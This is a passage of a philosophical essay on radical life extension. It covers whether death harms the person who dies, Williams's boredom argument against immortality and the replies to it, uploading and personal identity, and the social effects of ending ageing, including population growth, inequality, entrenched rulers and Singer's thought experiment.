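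McMahan says that a person's connection to her future self normally weakens as time passes. This makes a great difference to very long lives. Suppose, for illustration, that the connection halves every 50 years. A good year *t* years from now then counts for 2^(−*t*/50) of a good year today. For a 30-year-old, the year she turns 900 is 870 years away and counts for about as much as three minutes of the present year. If the connection halves every 200 years instead, it counts for about 18 days.

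If the weight given to a future year halves every 50 years and the yearly death rate is 0.07%, her whole future is worth 1/(0.0007 + ln 2/50), or about 69 present years, compared with 1,430 on a simple count. The same discount reduces what she would lose by dying today, without a cure, from 49 years to about 35. A cure would therefore make death at 30 about twice as bad, compared with 29 times as bad on a simple count.

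These numbers depend heavily on how the connection changes over long periods. A woman of 900 might remember nothing of being 30 and still be linked to that age because each decade's memories and plans overlap with those of the next. McMahan thinks this continuity is one of the things that give a person reason to care about her future. If it kept the weight of a future year from ever falling below 10%, her future would be worth about 190 years instead of 69.

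Her interests also change as she ages. At 30 she may have little interest in being alive at 900, but at 899 she will have a strong interest in it. At every age she will have good reason to want the next few decades. So McMahan's account supports postponing death again and again, but gives her much less reason today to make sacrifices for the distant result. He doesn't think it has to replace the simple count, which measures how much good is lost when someone dies. His account measures how strong an interest the person had in avoiding death.

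McMahan's view is less favourable to mind uploading. He thinks the connections must run through the same working brain tissue, so if somebody destroyed his body and made a perfect replica, he would have no self-interested reason to care what happened to it. Uploading would therefore be no help to him. Parfit thought a replica would be just as good as ordinary survival, so on his view uploading could save a person from everything they had reason to fear in death.

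### The dragon and the reversal test

In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, Bostrom (2005) uses a story to argue for fighting death. A dragon rules the world and eats ten thousand people every evening. Over the centuries people get used to this. They organise the delivery of victims efficiently, and their wise men explain that being eaten is natural and gives life its meaning. Eventually some scientists propose a missile. After much hesitation the king lets them build it, and it kills the dragon. The survivors then have to face the fact that they could have started sooner.

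In Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", the dragon stands for ageing. The story is good at exposing excuses for accepting death. Anyone who thinks death gives life its meaning has to explain why the same reason would not justify feeding people to a dragon. But the story assumes that the victims lose something by being eaten, so it does not answer Epicurus's argument that death is not bad for the person who dies. Its characters also never have to consider whether the missile they build to kill the dragon might kill everyone, so Bostrom's later comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery is closer to the choice AI presents.

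The moral Bostrom draws from "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" is also narrower than a call to end death. He wants people to have more healthy years, and thinks adding years of illness would be pointless. The dragon stands for aging, so killing it removes only one cause of death.

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a more general argument. They were writing about enhancing human intelligence, but the test works for anything that can be increased or reduced. Someone who thinks that increasing it would be bad, and that reducing it would also be bad, must believe that the present amount happens to be about the best possible. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so she needs to explain it. If she can't, she may simply be attached to what she is used to.

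LessWrong's *Reversal test* applies this to lifespan. Few people who oppose living to 150 would want everyone to die at 50, so they need a reason to think that about 80 years is right. One possible reason is that people have arranged their careers, families and pensions around lives of roughly this length, and a large change in either direction could be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord accept that good reasons can sometimes justify keeping things as they are.

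They have a further test for objections of this kind. Imagine that a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people protect themselves with a treatment that raises it by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, which will leave everyone cleverer than before unless they undo the treatment. If nobody would want to undo it, the original objection probably came largely from fear of change. Suppose, similarly, that pollution was going to shorten everyone's life by ten years, doctors found a drug that added ten, and then the pollution cleared. It is hard to imagine many people demanding that doctors withdraw the drug to return lifespans to their old length.

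Both tests compare the present lifespan with somewhat longer or shorter ones, so neither shows that people should live forever. The best length could be 150 years or 500. People could repeat the tests each time lifespans grew, but at some point they might find a good reason to stop extending life.

The deprivation account applies to more deaths, since it implies that any death that cuts off a good future is bad, at 900 as much as at 30. Nagel thought this might be true of nearly all deaths, because he believed experience is valuable enough to make life worth living even when the bad things in it outweigh the good. This is hard to accept, because patients who choose a general anaesthetic would rather have no experience than a very painful one. If someone's remaining years would contain mostly suffering, death does not deprive her of a good future. The account therefore supports postponing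 death for as long as life stays good, though boredom or a change of character might eventually stop it from being good. It gives no further reason to make death impossible. Postponement would be inadequate only for someone who thinks a life must never end to be worthwhile, and no medicine could guarantee an endless life.

Lucretius thought even postponing death was pointless. He wrote that however long we live, we take nothing away from the time we will spend dead, because that time has no end. This would matter if being dead were what made death bad. But Nagel observes that death is not a greater evil for Shakespeare than for Proust, though Shakespeare has been dead three centuries longer. A woman who died at 900 would be dead for just as long as if she had died at 80, but she would have had 820 more years of life.

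## Would a life without a fixed end be worth living?

Extra centuries of life would be no use to a person if she hated them, or if she had become somebody quite unlike herself. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought one of these would happen in any life that lasted long enough. Unlike the Epicureans, he thought that desires such as finishing one's work or seeing one's children grow up gave people good reason to regard death as a misfortune, but he didn't think such desires could last forever.

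### Williams's dilemma

Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek. In the play, a sixteenth-century court physician tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. It stops her ageing for 300 years. When the action begins, she is a celebrated singer with the body of a woman of about 40, and she no longer enjoys anything. Singing and silence now seem the same to her. She could take the elixir again, but she refuses and dies.

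Williams explains what has gone wrong by separating two kinds of desire. A person wants food, shelter and pain relief only on the assumption that she will be alive to need them. Someone who plans to kill herself next month may still want dinner tonight. Other desires, such as wanting to bring up a child or write a novel, give a person a reason to stay alive. Williams calls these categorical desires, and thinks a person who has lost all of them has no reason to go on.

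If Elina keeps the character she had at 40, only certain things can matter to her, and after 300 years she has done them. If she changes enough for new things to matter, she escapes boredom, but the person she becomes may have so little in common with the woman who took the elixir that the earlier woman gains nothing from the new life. Williams required that an endless life really be hers and offer some hope for what she cares about now. He thought no endless life could meet both conditions and stay interesting.

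He also thought this would happen to almost anyone with a human character, of whatever kind. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, find this remarkably pessimistic, especially the idea that boredom would set in after only 300 years. They quote the philosopher Connie Rosati, who points out that some people find nearly everything interesting and others are happy with very little. On her view, Elina's boredom reflects Elina's own character rather than how people in general would respond to such a long life.

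### Do pleasures wear out?

The best-known reply to Williams is John Martin Fischer's 1994 paper "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad". Fischer distinguishes pleasures that people may never want to repeat, such as climbing a mountain to prove to themselves that they can, from those they return to all their lives, such as good food, music, sex and prayer. The repeatable pleasures need spacing out, as the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020) notes in its summary of the paper, but Fischer sees no reason why they should ever stop being enjoyable if there is enough variety in between.

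Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin add projects with aims beyond one's own pleasure, such as curing diseases, writing novels or understanding physics. They suspect that Williams's supporters picture these projects as books in a very large library, which an immortal reader would eventually finish. But people keep writing books, and someone who read a novel at 20 may find more in it at 200. New friends also differ from old ones, and it would be odd for someone to say she had made so many friends that she could get nothing more from friendship.

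One of their weaker examples is a remark by the philosopher Corliss Lamont that he still loved water after drinking it for 62 years. Wanting water when thirsty is the kind of desire that Williams said gives nobody a reason to live. Fischer makes a more careful claim about a comfortable life with good meals and music every week but no love or achievement. He agrees that it would lack most of what people care about. He asks only whether the person living it would have any reason to prefer it to dying, and it seems clear that she would.

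*Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (Gorman, 2016) gives a better version of Williams's argument. The world may offer endless pursuits, but a person can take a real interest only in those that connect with what she already cares about. If she takes up oil painting just because she has eternity to fill, painting is only a way to pass the time. Williams called people "alienated" if their actions did not come from their own commitments. So she could keep finding new pursuits without ever finding another that interests her.

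Gorman also argues that boredom is a response to a lack of interest, not a lack of pleasure. A man who has watched his favourite film hundreds of times may still think it is excellent, but he has run out of ways to engage with it. Most boredom passes after a few hours or days. Williams feared a boredom that never passes, because the person believes, correctly, that nothing is left that could interest her.

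Gorman doesn't think everyone would reach this state. A painter who wants to surpass her best picture can want to do so again as soon as she succeeds. Someone who tries to do one good deed a day will not run out of good deeds to do, because other people's needs keep changing. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) suggests that the pursuit of knowledge and the desire for love and friendship might also be inexhaustible. People might also forget what they have done. After a thousand years away from the piano, a person could enjoy learning it again, although some people would find this futile if they suspected they had done it before.

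Gorman concludes that endless life would suit some people and not others, and that nobody can tell from an ordinary lifetime which kind they are. Parfit reportedly said he never tired of *The Marriage of Figaro*, but decades of enjoying it don't show that he would enjoy it forever. Burley (2009), in *Immortality and Meaning*, likewise finds that neither side of this debate has firm grounds for its claims.

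This uncertainty would matter more if anyone were offering an infinite life. Gorman's reconstruction relies on infinite time being long enough to use up any finite stock of interests. But at Bostrom's yearly death rate of 0.07%, only about one person in 1,100 would live for another 10,000 years. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin cite a higher estimate by the biologist Steven Austad, that people immune to ageing and disease would live for 5,775 years on average. Even then, fewer than one in five would live for 10,000 years. To argue that biological immortality would become intolerable, Williams's defenders need to show that people's interests would run out within centuries or a few millennia, and their only example of this is a character in a play.

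### Does valuing anything require a deadline?

Samuel Scheffler goes further than Williams in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He doubts that immortals could value things in anything like the human way, whereas Williams thought they would use up the things they valued. People have to decide what is most worth doing because they can't do everything before they die, and Scheffler thinks their ideas of what is valuable grew out of such choices. A being with unlimited time would never have to make them.

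Scheffler supports this with two further claims. The first is that a human life has stages, and being young or middle-aged means what it does because of its place in a series with an end. The second is that people understand safety, harm and benefit partly through the possibility of losing their lives, and someone who could not die would have much less to be brave about.

Oskam and Buben (2026) reply to each of these points in *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*. They argue that death is only one source of deadlines. For example, nobody can become the world's greatest hot-dog eater once hot-dog contests have died out. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin had already made the same point about visiting the pyramids before they crumble and seeing a child's first steps. On danger, Oskam and Buben argue that an immortal would in some ways have more to fear than a mortal. She could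 lose someone's love for good and have to live with the loss forever, whereas death eventually ends a mortal's regrets.

Oskam and Buben's answer on the stages of life draws on the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who held that people live through time as a continuous flow and divide it into periods only when they stop to think about it. A child does not wake up one morning as an adult. Oskam and Buben conclude that stages are abstractions, which immortals could apply to their pasts as easily as we do. This seems to dismiss stages too quickly, since people also use them to plan. A woman of 35 who is deciding whether to have children is thinking about the stages of her life, however smoothly she passes through them. Timothy Chappell's image of a rope, which they also use, is more persuasive. A rope consists of many overlapping strands, none of which has to run its whole length. A life could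 likewise get its shape from overlapping projects and the order in which a person takes them up. Death often interrupts several projects at once, so it is a poor way of completing a life anyway.

Scheffler's reasoning about where values come from also has a gap. People formed their values while expecting to die, but they could keep those values after they stopped expecting it. A man who learned thrift in a poor childhood may stay thrifty when he is rich. And if the belief that time is short shapes a person's values, then an immortal who wrongly thought she could die would value things just as we do. Oskam and Buben take this example from the philosopher Preston Greene and infer that Scheffler would have to defend the much stronger claim that a life has no value unless its time really is limited.

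Scheffler's argument doesn't apply to people whom medicine might stop from ageing. In a footnote, he assumes that a person either actually dies or necessarily lives forever. People who did not age would still die, at a time they could not predict. John Danaher, writing for IEET, a think tank sympathetic to life extension, complains that the two sides in this debate often talk past each other because they mean different things by "an immortal life".

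The philosopher Todd May suggests that people with unlimited time would take their friendships and ambitions less seriously, since they could always try again later. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call the resulting state motivation-boredom, in which a person still cares about things but lacks the motivation to pursue them. They answer that people who could still die would never be sure of getting another chance.

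People who did not age could still die, but they would feel much less pressure to act soon. A 60-year-old American woman who puts off a plan for ten years today has about a 10% chance of dying first. At a constant death rate of 0.07% a year, her chance would be 0.7%. Healthy people in their early twenties already face roughly that risk over their next ten years, yet they fall in love and train for careers with plenty of urgency. Some of that urgency comes from knowing that they will not stay young, so a society without ageing might well procrastinate more, but it is hard to believe that its members would stop caring about anything.

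### Is the person at 1,000 the one who wanted to live?

People might avoid boredom by changing as they go, but this leads back to the other half of Williams's dilemma. The philosopher David Lewis described such a case in "Survival and Identity" (1976), using the biblical figure Methuselah, who lived for 969 years. Lewis's Methuselah loses old memories as he gains new ones. At 150 he remembers hardly anything from before he was 20, and at 200 hardly anything from before 70. His opinions and character also change completely over a century or so. He learns not to set goals too far ahead, because he will have stopped caring about them by the time he could achieve them.

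Lewis thought that what matters in survival is that a person's later mental states resemble and depend on her earlier ones in the right way. Over Methuselah's long life, this relation fades. If it is too weak to count after 137 years, a figure Lewis chose arbitrarily, then no one person includes both Methuselah at 100 and Methuselah at 300. His life contains many overlapping persons, each lasting 137 years. When he spends his 300th birthday alone in his room, one of these persons began when he was 163 and another will last until he is 437. We would still say that there was one man in the room, since on that day they share one body and all their thoughts.

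On these figures, nobody who is 30 today would live to be 1,000, although an unbroken series of overlapping persons would link the 30-year-old to the 1,000-year-old. In Parfit's terms, the woman of 1,000 would be psychologically continuous with the woman of 30, through a chain of overlapping memories and plans, but perhaps hardly connected to her directly. He thought direct connections mattered more than continuity. In a 1971 paper he imagined beings with everlasting bodies and limited memories, and suggested that they might speak of their distant pasts as belonging to earlier selves.

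If a person is her living body or brain, then a woman of 1,000 is the same person she was at 30, whatever she has forgotten. But at 30 she may still not have much reason to look forward to being 1,000. McMahan's account of time-relative interests implies that her reason weakens as the psychological connections between her younger and older selves weaken, and Parfit would agree.

Still, Williams's dilemma leaves out the gradual way most people change. A seven-year-old wants almost nothing that he will want at 60, yet few people think growing up is a kind of death. The philosopher Aaron Smuts accuses Williams of ignoring lives in which a person gains new desires while keeping some of the old ones. Williams partly conceded this. In a passage that Gorman quotes, he writes that a future may lie "over the horizon" of a person's present interests, but that she might come to care about it if someone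 explained the changes that led there. For example, a woman of 30 who heard only that she would end up breeding orchids on a space station might feel nothing, but she might hope for that future if she learned how she would come to choose it.

So gradual change gives a person something worth wanting, but less than "living to 1,000" suggests. She gets a good next century and something like a descendant, who will want the century after that. She also has to give up some connection to her past to keep enjoying new things. Forgetting the piano lets her enjoy learning it again, but it breaks her connection with the woman who learned it before. A drug that gave her perfect memory would preserve that connection but might bring on Elina's boredom sooner.

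### What copying a mind would change

Uploading makes these questions harder because software can be in two places at once. Oskam and Buben remark that the idea conflicts with the dominant theories of personal identity, and a simple case shows why. Suppose a machine scans a woman's brain without harming her and starts up a copy that has all her memories. She goes home and dies of cancer a year later. Few people would say she is still alive because the copy is. Now suppose the scan destroys her brain. The copy is the same as before, so if she did not survive in the first case, it is hard to see how destroying her brain could make her survive in the second.

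Parfit thought a replica was as good as ordinary survival, so this would not trouble him, but it would trouble McMahan. In "The Singularity", David Chalmers (2010) suggests a more cautious procedure, in which surgeons would replace her neurons with electronic parts a few at a time while she stayed awake, so that she would never seem to stop existing. He thinks this is the safest form of uploading, and it avoids having two candidates for being her at once. But it could end with the same software as the destructive scan, and anyone who thinks that software would not be conscious will think the gradual procedure also kills her, only more slowly.

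Suppose the woman saves a copy of herself at 30, and someone starts it running 970 years later. If connectedness is what matters, the copy has a better claim to be the person who wanted to live than the 1,000-year-old who has been alive throughout. She could even arrange for the copy to restart from the age of 30 every hundred years. It would keep her character and never get bored, because it would not remember the previous centuries. That seems to give Williams everything he asked for, yet it is more like the same century repeated than a long life. People who hope to live for a thousand years must hope, in part, to add to what they have already done.

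### What would be left to do?

If superintelligence did end ageing, it would probably solve many other problems too, and that could weaken some of the best replies to Williams. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin expect people always to have new diseases to cure, but a technology that could keep bodies young for centuries might deal with new viruses before any doctor knew of them. Likewise, the person who does a good deed every day could run out of people who need her help.

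Bostrom takes up this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He supposes that technology has developed about as far as it can and that society has used it well. Machines do all the work and also take away the point of much that people do in their free time. Nobody has to exercise if a pill has the same effect, or study if a device can put the knowledge straight into their brain. A robot might even look after children better than their parents could.

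Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having a dull life. The feeling would be easy to remove, since people could use technology to alter their brains to find anything fascinating. But we may still think that a man who happily spends a thousand years counting blades of grass is missing something, even though he isn't bored. Bostrom adds that if we judge how interesting a life is strictly by novelty, it starts to become less interesting very early, because nothing that happens to an adult is as new as an infant's discovery that the world and other people exist.

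Bostrom responds to the loss of purpose by arguing that some aims require a person's own effort. Someone who sets out to climb a mountain on foot cannot achieve that by sending a robot. Games also require the player's own effort, and players care intensely about goals that somebody made up. Other people can give us purposes too, as when a friend wants you at her wedding and no machine can attend in your place. Bostrom adds that pleasure and the experience of beauty are worth having even when they serve no purpose.

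This is a fairly convincing picture of a good retirement. It is less convincing for people whose reason for living is that others depend on them. A surgeon who wants to save lives would not get what she wants from a very good simulation of surgery. She would have to become someone who cared about other things, and some people would rather stop living than change in that way.

### Being able to go on and being unable to stop

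The New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death?* (2019) describes a hypothetical elixir that is irreversible and makes suicide impossible. Most people would hesitate to drink it. Elina's elixir was much less frightening because it wore off after 300 years. Every proposed medical treatment for ageing is also much less frightening.

Being able to end one's life changes the decision. Gorman treats the choice as a gamble that could lead to an infinitely good life or an infinitely bad one, where decision theory offers little useful guidance, and recommends great caution. But a person who can stop does not risk an infinite loss. Suppose a 30-year-old woman could expect another 49 years without treatment. With treatment, she has 300 good years, then becomes permanently bored and takes ten more years to admit this and end her life. She still does better than she would have without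 treatment, unless each bored year is more than 25 times as bad as a good year is good. So although boredom is a reason to expect that people would eventually choose to die, it is not a reason to refuse the extra centuries.

How people could choose to die would depend on the treatment. If they had to repeat it every few years, they could refuse the next dose, as Elina did. They would then start to age again and would have decades to change their minds. After a permanent cure, they would have to kill themselves or ask for help, and the law often forbids helping people who are not ill. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a doctor who had helped an 86-year-old man die. The man was tired of life but had no serious disease.

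People could also be mistaken in choosing to die. Someone with severe depression believes that nothing will ever interest her again, and this may feel to her just like the permanent boredom that Gorman describes. If she ended her life in a world without ageing, she would lose an average of 1,430 years. If a bored year is as bad as a good year is good, waiting ten more years would be worthwhile for even a 1% chance that her interest would come back. This is a strong argument for long waiting periods and for treating depression first, but not for waiting forever, because her chance of recovery presumably falls each time she waits and nothing changes.

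Being able to choose when to die might itself be a burden. The philosopher J. David Velleman argued in "Against the Right to Die" (1992) that once people have the option of dying, others may expect them to justify staying alive. Nobody now has to explain why she is still alive at 80, but a woman of 800 might have to, especially if younger people wanted her job or house.

The option of dying doesn't answer every objection. It doesn't address changes of character, because the woman of 1,000 may be content and have no wish to die, even though the woman of 30 who wanted to live has got very little of what she hoped for. The younger woman could leave instructions for doctors to end her life if she ever lost all her present values, but her contented successor would surely be entitled to cancel them. The option also doesn't protect people who have altered their brains so that they can never be bored,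 because they wouldn't notice if their lives became empty and so would never use it.

Uploading could take away the option to die, which would bring it closer than any medicine to irreversible immortality. A person who runs as software dies only if somebody deletes every copy, and she may be unable to check that they have. Whoever controls the computers could restart her after she had chosen to die, or edit out her wish to die.

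## What would much longer lives do to society?

A very long life could be good for the person who lives it and still be bad for other people. The most common worries are that the world would become overcrowded, that only the rich would get life-extending treatment, and that the old would never give up their power. The philosopher Peter Singer raised a stranger worry in 1991, arguing that people who lived longer would take the place of others who would have enjoyed life more.

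### Would the world fill up?

The best-known projection is for Sweden. *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (Gavrilov and Gavrilova, 2010) starts with the country's 2005 population and assumes that women keep having children at that year's rate and that nobody ages any further after 60. It projects that the population would grow by only 22% over a hundred years, from 9.1 million to 11.0 million.

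*Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, by More, describes other scenarios for Sweden's population. Without any treatment, it falls by about a third, and if a tenth of people take the treatment, it falls by 28%. If the treatment also makes people younger, starting when they are 40, the population grows by 47%. More, who has campaigned for life extension for decades, considers these effects modest. But ending ageing has a larger effect than the 22% growth suggests, because the population would otherwise have shrunk. Sweden would have about 11 million people in 2105 instead of 6 million.

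In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* (2018), the two researchers say they chose Sweden for its excellent records and that the world as a whole would need a separate study. Swedish women also have few children. They had about 1.8 each in 2005, and *Sweden Population Pyramid* (2026) puts the current figure at 1.45, compared with a world average of 2.23. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself.

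A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. Start with 1,000 people of the same age, and suppose that every generation has its children at 30. The table gives the number of people alive after 300 years:

| Children per couple | If everyone dies at 90 | If nobody ever dies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2,000 |
| 1.5 | 230 | 3,800 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 122,000 | 171,000 |

With three children per couple, the population grows rapidly whether or not people die, and abolishing death makes it only 40% larger. With one child per couple, it almost disappears if people die and levels off at 2,000 if they don't. Gavrilov and Gavrilova give the general rule that if each generation is *r* times as large as the one before, and *r* is less than 1, the total never exceeds 1/(1 − *r*) times the first generation. One child per couple makes *r* one-half, so the population can at most double.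 People who did not age would still die in accidents, so with one child per couple their numbers would eventually fall.

Over a few decades, though, death rates can affect population size more than birth rates do. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares how many fewer people countries would lose by 2050 if they lowered their death rates to Japan's or immediately raised fertility to replacement level. Bulgaria had 6.9 million people in 2021, and the United Nations expects it to have 5.5 million in 2050. Higher fertility would raise that to 5.9 million, and lower death rates would raise it to 6.3 million. At least 28 countries would keep more people through lower death rates than through higher fertility.

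The projection for the whole world is more worrying than Sweden's. If people kept having about 130 million babies a year, as they do now, and everyone had a 0.07% chance of dying each year, the population would grow from eight billion to about 20 billion within a century. *What happens when we defeat aging*, a thread on an internet forum, quotes a similar global forecast. In that forecast, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rises above 600 parts per million, even with quite optimistic assumptions about clean energy, and reducing hunger might become nearly impossible. The forecasters assumed no food technology beyond what they could already foresee. An AI that could end ageing might well improve farming and energy too, but nobody can count on that.

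De Grey has a different reply, reported in Singer's *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1,000 Years?* (2012). A treatment for ageing would delay or abolish menopause, so women could wait much longer to have children. If they had them at 60 rather than 30, half as many generations would be born in a century. But the same treatment would also let people keep having children. If each couple had just one child every hundred years and very few people died, the population would still double in a little under 200 years. Projections based on today's birth rates leave out these later children, and nobody knows whether people would want a second family at 150.

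John K. Davis, a philosopher who defends life extension with some conditions, once argued that it could be right even if it caused overcrowding. Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* describes his example, in which 17 out of 100 people want a treatment that would give them 500 extra years each, and the other 83 prefer ordinary lives of 100 years. The 17 have 8,500 years at stake and the 83 have 8,300, so Davis would allow the treatment. This is an odd way to settle a disagreement, since it gives people more say the longer they hope to live.

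Davis's later proposal, which he calls Forced Choice, is better. In his book *New Methuselahs* (2018), he suggests letting people extend their lives or have as many children as they wish, but not both. He acknowledges in Orbiter's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension* that the policy would be hard to enforce and will remind many people of China's one-child policy. Unlike Chinese parents, people could escape the limit by refusing the treatment, though a thousand years is a lot to give up for a third child. Allowing each treated couple one child would be strict enough by Gavrilov and Gavrilova's rule. *Life Extension and Overpopulation*, which Davis wrote with a co-author, also answers the objection that life extension would be wrong because governments would probably fail to impose any limit.

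More thinks overpopulation would not justify withholding treatment even if it happened. A doctor would not refuse to cure a child of pneumonia because the world had too many people, and nobody opposes safer cars on those grounds. This argument seems right, but it supports only a claim to treatment, not a claim to unlimited children as well.

### A treatment only the rich can afford

Singer notes that people in rich countries can already expect to live about 30 years longer than people in the poorest ones. He fears that a cure for ageing would leave the poor majority dying when the rich were only a tenth of the way through their lives. Some critics conclude that such a cure would be worse than none.

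On the deprivation account, a life-extending treatment could even make poor people's deaths worse. A woman who dies of old age at 80 today loses a few years. If a treatment existed that she could not afford, she could lose more than a thousand years because she was poor. Davis calls this the death burden and, according to the Wellcome Collection's catalogue, gives a chapter to it and the distress of watching others live on. If she never had a realistic chance of paying, Kai Draper would presumably say that she had still lost only a few years. Either way, she would live just as long as if nobody had invented the treatment.

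The best reply, from the philosopher John Harris, is that hospitals give some patients kidney transplants even though they cannot provide them for everyone. Stopping the rich from living longer would not lengthen the lives of the poor. Davis compares denying the rich longer lives to suttee, the old Indian custom in which a widow burned on her husband's funeral pyre.

Davis's compromise is to let people buy the treatment as soon as it works and to tax them a bit more to help pay for others. Agar, in a review of *New Methuselahs*, doubts that a small tax would be enough if the first treatments were very expensive. Some arithmetic supports him. If 1% of people could afford the treatment, even a tax on each of them equal to its full price would raise the share who have it to only 2%. If half of all people could afford it, the same tax would cover everyone, so the tax helps most once the treatment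 is fairly cheap.

De Grey expects the price of a cure for ageing to fall, as it did for computers and AIDS drugs, but the history of AIDS drugs is less reassuring than he implies. Effective combinations reached rich countries in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer, Cipla, offered one for $350 a year. The price fell only after years of campaigning and competition from generic copies, and millions of Africans died in the meantime. How long the poor had to wait for a cure for ageing would also depend partly on what governments did about patents.

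Another objection is that money spent on life extension could do more good elsewhere, for example by bringing clean water to people who lack it. Davis accepts that someone who controlled all of a society's spending might have to meet such needs first. But nobody does, and he thinks a donor or official who controls only one budget may reasonably spend it on life extension. Agar answers that we can still criticise how people use the money they control. A billionaire is free to buy a fleet of Porsches or fund research on ageing, but he could have done something morally better. Agar is right about that, although the criticism applies much more strongly to the Porsches than to the research.

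### Rulers and owners who never leave

The comparison with kidney transplants works only if a life-extending treatment does not harm people who go without it. It might harm them if it let the same people stay rich and powerful for centuries.

Some rulers have held power until they died because nobody could remove them. Stalin died in office in 1953 and Mao in 1976, and within a few years their successors had freed prisoners from the Soviet labour camps and begun to open China's economy. But a ruler's death usually changes less. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that their regimes nearly always survived them.

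Many dictators also lose power long before old age. If a ruler's rivals have a 5% chance of removing him each year, he will last about 20 years on average even if he never ages. Ending ageing would matter most for the few rulers who are almost secure. A ruler who did not age and had only a 0.5% chance of being overthrown each year could expect to stay in power for about 175 years.

Term limits would ensure turnover in many other offices. Judges on the US Supreme Court serve for life. If all nine had a 0.07% yearly chance of dying and none retired, death would open a seat about once every 160 years. With fixed 18-year terms, a seat would open every two years. But term limits are little use against a ruler who can have them abolished, as Xi Jinping did in China in 2018.

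Private fortunes are harder to limit. If a fortune grows by 3% a year and the economy grows by 2%, the fortune becomes seven times as large relative to the economy in two centuries. When an owner dies today, heirs often divide the fortune and governments often tax it. A 40% tax on estates once every 30 years takes about as much as a yearly tax of 1.7% on the whole fortune, so a government could in principle replace the estate tax with a yearly one. In practice, yearly taxes on wealth have been hard to sustain. Twelve countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had one in 1990, but only four did in 2017. Owners can move their money abroad, and much of what they own is hard to value. People who had accumulated wealth for centuries would also have longer to lobby against the tax.

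No law can limit how long a person stays influential. The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) studied what happened in the fields of 452 eminent scientists in biology and medicine after they died. Scientists who had never worked with the dead researcher began publishing about 8% more in those fields. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge the researcher while she was alive, or unable to get past her allies. Small delays in many fields could add up over centuries, though an effect of 8% does not suggest that science would stop if scientists no longer died.

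Voters also influence a society for as long as they live. Constantin (2019), in *Youth Is a Strategic Resource. Can Medical Science Slow Aging?*, expects longer lives to bring conflict between generations. The young could be badly outnumbered. If the population stayed constant and life expectancy rose from 80 years to Bostrom's 1,430, the share of people under 30 would fall from more than a third to about 2%. Still, people change their minds. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in 2023, much too fast for the deaths of older opponents to explain. And people whose brains stayed young might change their minds more easily than old people do now.

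### Kass and Callahan on making room

Leon Kass, who also opposes life extension on other grounds, thinks that someone who craves ever more youth for herself has turned away from having children and from any purpose beyond her own life. In his view, children renew the world because everything is new to them, and they can take their place in it only if their elders eventually give up theirs. Harbut (2019) notes in *How Should One Live Everlasting Life?* that Kass also claims love and aspiration would change if people no longer feared death.

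Daniel Callahan, who co-founded the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, argued in *Setting Limits* (1987) that by their late seventies or early eighties, most people have had the chance to do the main things a life offers, such as working, loving and raising a family. After that, he said, the old should care most about the young and the society they will leave behind. He wanted medicine to relieve old people's suffering but not to aim at prolonging their lives, partly because he thought the old had already had their fair share.

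Neither argument shows that the old have to die to make room. They could leave their posts after 30 years and start again at the bottom of another profession, which few 70-year-olds now have the energy to do. Older workers also don't simply take jobs from younger ones. According to the IMF's *The Longevity Dividend* (2025), employment in Europe rose by 17 million in a decade, and workers over 50 accounted for 90% of the increase. But a company has only one head, so top positions would still need limits.

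Kass is more persuasive about children. A town with a constant population of 10,000 and a life expectancy of 80 has about 125 births a year. With a life expectancy of 1,430, it would have seven, hardly enough for one small school class. Most adults would rarely meet a child, and a child would have few others to play with. Term limits and taxes would not solve this problem. People might still accept having so few children around in return for not losing their parents. They could not have both more children and such long lives unless the population was free to grow.

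Kass's complaint about selfishness is much weaker. A mother who wants to live to see her great-grandchildren grow up is not turning away from posterity. People who expect to be alive in 300 years also have a selfish reason to look after the climate, while the old people Callahan describes would have to do so out of generosity.

### Singer's drug

Singer's 1991 thought experiment concerns the children who would not be born if people lived longer. He imagined a drug that slows ageing from middle age and raises the average lifespan from 75 to 150. People would spend the extra years in about the health of someone in their sixties or seventies today, and life would seem less fresh, so they would enjoy those years a little less than the earlier ones. Singer also assumed the Earth could support only a limited number of people, so if each person lived twice as long, only half as many could be born.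 He concluded that nobody should develop the drug.

Reason gives the figures that the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford used to work through this. On a scale from 0 to 10, people have a happiness of 5 during their first 75 years and 4 during the next 75, so those who take the drug average 4.5. In a world with room for a billion people, 150 years would look like this:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
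|---|---|---|
| People alive at any time | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| People who live out their lives | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Happiness in each life | 5 × 75 = 375 | 4.5 × 150 = 675 |
| Total happiness | 750 billion | 675 billion |

Each person who takes the drug has 80% more happiness over her life, but total happiness falls by a tenth. A billion people gain 300 units each, or 300 billion in all. Another billion people, who would have had 375 units each, or 375 billion in all, are never born. The difference is the 75 billion units that Singer counts against the drug. His conclusion therefore depends on treating the happiness that unborn people would have had as a loss, and on counting that loss more than four-fifths as much as a gain to someone who exists. If it counts for less than four-fifths, the drug is worth having.

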